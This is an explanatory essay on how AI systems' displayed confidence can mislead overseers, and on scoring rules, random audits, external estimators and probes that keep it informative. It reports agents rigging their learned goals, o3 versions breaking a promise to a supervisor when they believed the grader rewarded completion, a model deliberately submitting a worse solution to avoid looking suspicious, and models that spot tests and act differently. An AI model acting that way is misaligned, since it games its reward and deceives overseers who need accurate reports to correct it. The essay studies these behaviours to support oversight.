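In the full sample, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The agents that had always played their best learned more than those that reacted to their own trainer (p = 0.015) or to someone else's (p = 0.024). The researchers measured learning in later games in which every agent played its best.

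An agent that has learned little can't noticeably misbehave, because its best moves are already poor. The researchers therefore separately analysed the trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines a game. Among these, the 10 people whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper's introduction states more generally that the reactive behaviour increased feedback, but the full sample does not support this. Performance no longer differed significantly in this smaller group, but that comparison is unreliable because the researchers had selected the group by performance.

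Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agent learned less well. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needed to choose among the best few. Trainers may also have grown frustrated and given worse feedback. In either case, the influence came from a rule that programmers wrote, so the experiment can't show whether training would lead a learner to behave this way.

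### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A learner has another incentive to manage its questions if the answers help determine what it will be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. The child will then earn a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if the answer was "banker", or 1 for becoming a doctor if it was "doctor".

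| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from mother / father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father will say "doctor" | 100% / 0% | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% / 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% / 50% | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is riggable if the learner's behaviour can change the goal it expects to end up with. More exactly, it is unriggable if

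$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every way of behaving $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete record of actions and answers and $R$ is a possible reward function. In the riggable case in the table, asking the mother always makes banking the goal, so the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking her cost 1 point, the child would still do it, for a total of 9 instead of 1.

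An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard, in which facts about the world determine the goal and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts. When the parents agree, the child gets the same answer from either. When their answers are independent, asking the father instead of the mother doesn't change the odds of each answer, but half the time the parents would disagree, so the choice of parent determines the goal.

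An unriggable process can still give an agent a harmful incentive. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent has an incentive to swap the goals.

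Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem, in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one setting, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither parent treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it estimated its reward for going straight for the banker's money as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it had asked, its reward would have been less than 1. The agent learned not to ask, and its true reward was −0.1.

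Whether a coding agent faces this incentive depends on how its work is graded. In the example about version numbers, the company's package list determines whether epochs matter. If the grader checks the code against that list, asking the user can only reveal the requirement. If the grader checks the code only against requirements the user has stated, the agent has fewer requirements to meet if it doesn't ask. Armstrong's agents operated on a 12-square grid and knew how each parent would answer or how likely each answer was, so the results show that the incentive can exist, but not how often language models face it.

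### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change anyone's payoff. "I'm confident in this answer" is often a message of this kind. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* that if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, its messages can't be informative in equilibrium. An agent that always wants its work accepted would claim to be confident every time if the overseer believed such claims, so the overseer has no reason to believe them.

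Messages can be informative when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. Suppose an agent gains 1 point when the overseer accepts its work unchecked, loses $d$ points if an error gets through, and gets 0 if the overseer checks. If the chance of error is $p$, the agent expects to score $1 - dp$ from unchecked acceptance, so it says "sure" when $p$ is below $1/d$. As in the earlier example, a check takes the overseer 5 minutes and an error wastes 60, so the overseer wants to check whenever $p$ is above 8.3%. If all values of $p$ are equally common, the results are as follows.

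| Agent's loss from an error ($d$) | Says "sure" when $p$ is below | Average $p$ after "sure" | Overseer's best response to "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 4.2% | Accept |
| 8 | 12.5% | 6.3% | Accept |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | Check anyway |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | Check anyway |

At 12, the agent and the overseer agree on which work needs checking. At 8, some work that the overseer would prefer to check goes unchecked, but "sure" is still worth believing. At 5, the agent says "sure" so readily that the overseer does better by ignoring it.

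*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the general problem. In its equilibria, the sender reveals only which range its information falls into, much as the agent here reveals only which side of a line $p$ is on. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk is sometimes credible but does not generally work. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports that people's messages became less informative as their preferences diverged.

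Some of what an agent reports isn't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so a sender can withhold it but can't lie. A log of tests that the overseer can rerun is closer to verifiable information than a statement of confidence is. Cheap-talk theory also assumes that the sender chooses its messages for their effect. If a model hedges out of habit instead, its hedging may be informative even when its rewards conflict with the overseer's interests, but training on those rewards can gradually remove the habit.

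### Triage on a misleading signal

When a system's confidence is misleading, checking its least confident outputs can catch fewer errors than checking at random. In the earlier triage example, a system made 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 70 of them were among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence. Suppose only 10 of the errors were among those 200. Reviewers who checked them would catch 10 errors, while checking 200 outputs at random would catch 20 on average.

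Triage catches more errors than random checking only if the flagged outputs have a higher error rate than the rest. Here the flagged outputs are 20% of the total but contain 10% of the errors. Their error rate is 5%, compared with 11.3% for the 800 confident outputs. Reviewers who assume that the confident outputs are at least as good as the flagged ones will expect at most 40 errors among those 800, but there are 90.

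Real hedges can be more useful than this and still miss most errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By calculation from the paper's figures, about 17% of all answers were hedged. Checking those answers would find more errors than checking the same number at random, but it would miss about 75% of the errors.

The models' answers also rarely indicated that they relied on a guess about missing context. Some prompts left out what the question referred to, so the models had to either guess or respond with a clarifying question. Their answers were wrong 52% of the time, but only 27 of 471 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

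A learner can influence its own evaluation without any strategy. A model with a firm misconception may state it plainly and hedge something true that it finds harder. A learner that modelled its overseer could produce the same pattern deliberately, by sounding sure where it expected to be wrong. Counting errors among hedged and unhedged answers can show that the signal is misleading, but not whether the cause was a misconception or a strategy.

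### Reinforcement learning and the grader's wishes

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader by changing those beliefs and observing what the model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The conflict between the grader and leadership mattered because a model might otherwise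 assume that both wanted the same thing.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
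| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of its gap therefore came from becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

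The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the learner's tendency to side with the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law grew during the run, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the side the learner took changed much less. This makes it less likely that the increase arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents, an explanation the researchers also examined and rejected.

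Training that rewards cheating on tests had a similar effect in other models. For one stylistic choice, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results are consistent with the learner modelling its overseer, because the copies changed their behaviour without receiving any grades under the new preferences. But the o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognise such a conflict as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want, so asking a model whom it would obey is a poor way to find out.

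Højmark and colleagues did not measure hedges, questions or stated confidence, so their results are not direct evidence that models display doubt strategically. A model can act on what it thinks a grader wants without considering what the grader would conclude from a hedge. The closest case they cite comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model considered an overseer's reaction, but it was trying to control how capable it looked rather than how uncertain, and this is one reported incident.

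We know of no experiment that directly tests whether a model hedges or sounds sure in order to change what its overseer does. The method of opposing beliefs could test this. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that reviewers check the answers that sound unsure, teach another copy that reviewers pick answers to check at random, and give both the same questions. A model that hedges from habit should hedge its wrong answers equally often in both cases. If the copy that expects checks on unsure answers hedges fewer of its errors but gets as many questions right, it is probably choosing how sure to sound based on the effect on reviewers.

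## Ways to keep the signal informative

As the previous examples show, training, habit or a misconception can distort a learner's displayed uncertainty. Overseers can respond by grading the confidence itself, checking some outputs that look fine, getting a second estimate from another source, or changing what graders see.

### Grading the confidence itself

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and the eventual outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared gap between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

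$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

If a model is penalised by the square of the gap between its stated chance of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its expected penalty is lowest when it states its true chance. With a true chance of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating either 0.9 or 0.3 gives 0.33. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if an honest report minimises the expected penalty. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one isn't proper, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

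The Brier score would be a poor reward by itself, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a point for correctness:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance earns $p^2$ on average, so a 60% answer is worth 0.36 and a deliberately wrong one is worth 0. Not every proper rule works here. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the 60% answer would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would be the better choice.

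Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so the model would often lack information. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested the same reward on three models trained on maths. Each pair of figures in the table compares the ordinary right-or-wrong reward with the reward that includes the Brier term.

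| Model and test | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani) | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Same model, other subjects | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Same model, other subjects | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
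| Same model, other subjects | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Same model, other subjects | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved in every row, though the models' confidence was still off by 20 points or more on subjects outside the training data. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but Llama's fell by 7 points on maths.

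Better calibration did not always make stated confidence more useful for deciding which answers to check. After training, Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B had a much lower calibration error on other subjects, but its AUROC was only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Its confidence levels were more realistic but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so an overseer who checked the least confident answers would find only slightly more errors than one who picked at random.

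Lee and Lee's own method has the model rate its reasoning separately from its answer. It penalises any gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This lowered calibration error on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19, and Llama lost only 3 points of accuracy on maths. But with these extra penalties, the reward no longer favours an honest report. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating about 48% confidence in its answer. That may offset some overconfidence, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

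A scoring rule can also be used without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model on a version of the Brier score that covers each confidence value the model could write, and proves that this version is also proper. Yeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and edit its answers instead. They estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using answers already marked right or wrong, and have another model rewrite the answer with hedges that convey the adjusted figure. All these methods need marked answers, which are plentiful for maths and trivia but scarce for work that takes an expert an hour to check.

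### Confident errors that nobody scores

A proper scoring rule loses its effect if the stated confidence determines whether anyone applies it. Suppose a team checks only answers with a stated confidence below 80%. A model with a 60% chance of being right faces an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%. If it states 90%, nobody checks the answer and the penalty is zero. Training would then push the model towards stating 90%, and would push harder if the team counted unchecked answers as correct.

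The team can restore the incentive by checking a random share of the confident answers and giving each of those checks more weight. If $R$ is the reward an answer would get when checked, and $\pi$ is its chance of being checked, the model receives $R/\pi$ for a checked answer and nothing for an unchecked one. Its average reward is

$$\pi \times \frac{R}{\pi} + (1-\pi) \times 0 = R$$

which is the same as if the team had checked everything. If the team checks 5% of the confident answers, each one counts 20 times. The expected penalty for stating 0.9 is then 0.05 × 20 × 0.33 = 0.33, and honesty is again the better choice.

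Dividing each checked answer's penalty by its chance of being checked works only if that chance is never zero. Small chances also make training noisy. If 5% of confident answers are checked, a wrong answer stated at 90% confidence has its Brier penalty multiplied by 20, from 0.81 to 16.2, while the 19 out of 20 confident answers that go unchecked have no effect. Checking 20% of confident answers would reduce the multiplier to 5 but require four times as many checks.

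The team also has to know each answer's chance of being checked, so it should fix the sampling plan in advance and record it. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) does this in a human audit of 600 responses. The researchers deliberately over-sample some kinds of response and keep each response's sampling probability so that they can correct for this.

Checks prompted by complaints are harder to correct for. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examined cases where researchers learn only some of the outcomes that a perfectly calibrated model predicted. When the model's own prediction determined which outcomes they learned, the model still looked calibrated, though the estimates were less precise where data were scarce. When the outcome itself affected whether they learned it, the model looked miscalibrated. Weighting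 corrected the estimates in both cases, but it requires knowing how likely each outcome was to be observed, and a software team rarely knows how likely a user is to report a given error.

### What a random audit costs and shows

Random audits use up checks that could have gone to doubtful outputs. In the earlier triage example, reviewers could check 200 of 1,000 outputs, 100 of which were wrong. Suppose they check the 150 least confident outputs and 50 chosen at random from the remaining 850. For the table, suppose also that errors are spread evenly within the 200 least confident outputs, which contain 70 errors if confidence is informative and 10 if it is misleading.

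| How reviewers use 200 checks | Errors found if confidence is informative | Errors found if it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 least confident outputs | 70 | 10 |
| The 150 least confident and 50 at random from the rest | About 55 | About 13 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 20 |

With the audit, reviewers catch about 15 fewer errors when the signal is good and only about 3 more when it is bad. The audit is a poor way to catch errors, but it is useful because reviewers learn something about outputs they would otherwise never see.

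Fifty random checks are still too few to show reliably whether confidence is informative or misleading. The error rate among the other 850 outputs is 5.6% if confidence is informative and 10.9% if it is misleading, so the audit will find about three errors in the first case and five in the second. A team that treated four or more errors as a warning would raise a false alarm about 30% of the time and miss a misleading signal nearly 20% of the time. With 500 random checks, it would expect about 28 errors if confidence is informative and 54 if it is misleading, and a cut-off of 40 would be wrong less than 2% of the time either way. A team that audits 50 outputs in every batch could pool 500 checks after ten batches, as long as the system has not changed.

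The number of errors among the 150 doubtful outputs also helps show whether the system's low confidence is informative. If 52 are wrong, the low confidence is clearly identifying real problems. If only seven or eight are wrong, the system may be very reliable or its errors may be among the other outputs, and the team needs the random checks to tell which.

Reviewers also have to combine the two groups correctly. Dividing all the errors found by all the checks would give an error rate of about 28% with the informative signal and 6% with the misleading one, when the true rate is 10% in both cases. The correct method weights each group by its share of all outputs:

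$$0.15 \times 35\% + 0.85 \times 5.6\% \approx 10\%, \qquad 0.15 \times 5\% + 0.85 \times 10.9\% \approx 10\%$$

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, develop this approach for language models. They use stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, then check a random sample from each. The confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, because the accuracy estimates come entirely from the checks. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam-style questions, 200 checks estimated accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. The typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks, because most of the answers were in a few large groups that got too few checks.

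The calculated typical error for 200 checks chosen entirely at random is about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped only slightly. A team that mainly wants to know how often a system is wrong could ignore confidence and lose little accuracy. Sorting by confidence saves far more effort when the aim is to find the errors.

An AI judge could make audits cheaper, but people still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share $a$ of all the answers, the true accuracy is

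$$\theta = \frac{a - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

When $s$ and $\alpha$ are close together, a small error in measuring either one greatly changes the result. A judge that accepts every answer from a model with 80% accuracy is right 80% of the time but provides no information. Choi and colleagues tested 56 judge-model pairs. Even under favourable assumptions, only six needed fewer human labels than a random audit by people, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

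Finally, the audits have to be unpredictable, because a system that could tell which outputs would be audited could report its confidence honestly on those and overstate it on the rest.

### Estimates from outside the system

A second model can estimate whether an answer is right without relying on the confidence the first one displays. Hayes and colleagues built an estimator that ranks answers far better than stated confidence does, and hedges hardly change its estimates. It also separated right answers from wrong ones on questions that some models got right and others got wrong, so its estimates didn't depend only on how hard the question was.

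Their results also show the limits of correcting a system's own numbers. Across the models they tested, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.299. A simple correction fitted to marked answers reduced this to 0.034, below the external estimator's 0.107, so an overseer who wants realistic percentages could use the corrected numbers. But the correction did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so an overseer who has to choose which answers to check needs the estimator.

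The estimator takes little compute to run because it processes each answer once, but it needs newly marked answers when the models change. On 13 models that were not in its training data, its average AUROC was 0.814. On four of these, its calibration error averaged 0.26 at first and about 0.06 after the researchers adjusted it with 100 marked answers from each model. Hayes and colleagues found it weakest on the hardest questions, where even right answers contain hedges. They could train it only in English and only on tasks with answers that a program or another model can mark.

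An external estimator is most useful when it disagrees with the system. If the system states an answer firmly but the estimator rates it poorly, the answer may be a confident error that ordinary triage would skip. Developers would weaken this check if they also used the estimator's scores as a training reward, since the system could learn to write answers that score well whether or not they are right.

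### Readings of internal activity

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small program that reads this activity and predicts whether the answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activity after a model had processed a question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

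*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with a probe of its internal state. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two news sources outside its training data. On one of these sources, the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.587). The model's internal state therefore contained information missing from its stated probabilities.

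A probe can recover only what the internal state contains, and may not recover all of that. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) finds that simple linear probes, which look for a single pattern, capture much but not all of the available signal. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its probe missed errors caused by gaps in the model's ability more often than errors on problems the model nearly solved. This is a more serious weakness for an overseer, because a model that nearly solved a problem may get it right on a second attempt, whereas one that lacks the ability needs someone else to do the work.

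Other tools translate internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model is trained to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another copy is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This matters for audits because a model might treat them differently from ordinary use. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so Anthropic's researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

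Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, is therefore concentrating on methods that could help with safety within 18 months. The team does not yet consider readings of internal activity reliable enough to be a primary defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the strengths and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

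For now, a probe is better suited to choosing which outputs people should check than to replacing the checks. Outside users usually can't use one, because the companies that sell access to the leading models don't reveal the models' internal activity. As with an external estimator, training a model to score well on the probe could teach it to change the activity the probe measures without making fewer mistakes.

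### Separating correctness from confidence

Graders who see a hedge may mark down a right answer, and a confident tone may lead them to accept a wrong one. A team can prevent this by splitting the grading into steps:

1. Remove the stated confidence and the hedges from the answer, and store them.
2. Have a grader decide whether the remaining claims are right.
3. Compare the stored confidence with that verdict, using a proper scoring rule.

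The grader's preference for firm wording then cannot affect the verdict. A model earns a good confidence score only when its confidence matches how often it is right.

Meyer and colleagues tested a simple version of this on 100 biographical claims. DeepSeek Flash stated its confidence in each claim, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing those figures. Sonnet was still unreliable. It marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article, but the researchers overturned 15 of these verdicts after reading the evidence themselves. Without that correction, many of DeepSeek's sound claims would have looked like confident errors.

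Knowing the source of a response can also influence graders. In the audit of mathematical proofs, annotators did not see which model wrote a response, how that model had been trained or the automatic checkers' verdict. This guards against graders marking a model by its reputation or simply agreeing with the checkers.

Removing hedges requires care because some of them are part of the claim. "This drug may cause drowsiness" is a statement about the drug, and deleting "may" makes it false. Confidence is easier to separate from the answer when the model reports it as a percentage in a separate field. The team can then hide that field without changing the answer, although the answer may still contain hedges.

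One could reasonably object that hiding doubt throws away useful information. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia study, stated confidence was an excellent guide to which answers were wrong, so a grader who never saw it would have missed many warnings. Doubt can also help a grader see where to look, as the coding agent's question about epochs did for the developer.

The objection is strongest when graders can't check the answer properly. But their verdicts would then largely repeat the model's own confidence, and training on them would reward the model for sounding sure. It would be better to let graders mark an answer as unjudgeable, as the proof audit does, and send it to someone with more time or expertise.

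When graders can check the answer, a team can keep most of the information in the learner's stated confidence by showing it only after the grader's first verdict. The grader may then look again, and the team records both verdicts. The displayed doubt is helping if the second look mostly uncovers real errors, but if it mostly leads the grader to reject right answers, the grader is reacting to the tone. This takes longer, so a team might do it for only a sample of answers. Users and reviewers outside the grading process should still see the doubt from the start, because they need it to decide what to check and how far to rely on the answer.

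### Showing a track record beside the doubt

Overseers also need to know how often answers at a given confidence level have been right. Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise number too much, even when the system is well calibrated on average. A display could add the system's track record, for example that 41 of the last 50 answers it rated above 90% were right. The overseer would then know that those answers were wrong nearly a fifth of the time, although the ratings implied less than a tenth.

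In the Tetris experiment, agents performed better when their trainers saw lines cleared instead of uncertainty, though the difference could have been due to chance. No group saw both, so the experiment didn't test whether adding a performance figure would have stopped trainers from pressing keys just to lower the uncertainty bar. The figure would at least have shown them that their extra feedback was not helping.

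The performance figure has to come from random audits, or from checks weighted to correct for how likely each output was to be checked. If it came only from outputs that looked doubtful, a system could improve its record by sounding sure of its mistakes, because those mistakes would never be counted.
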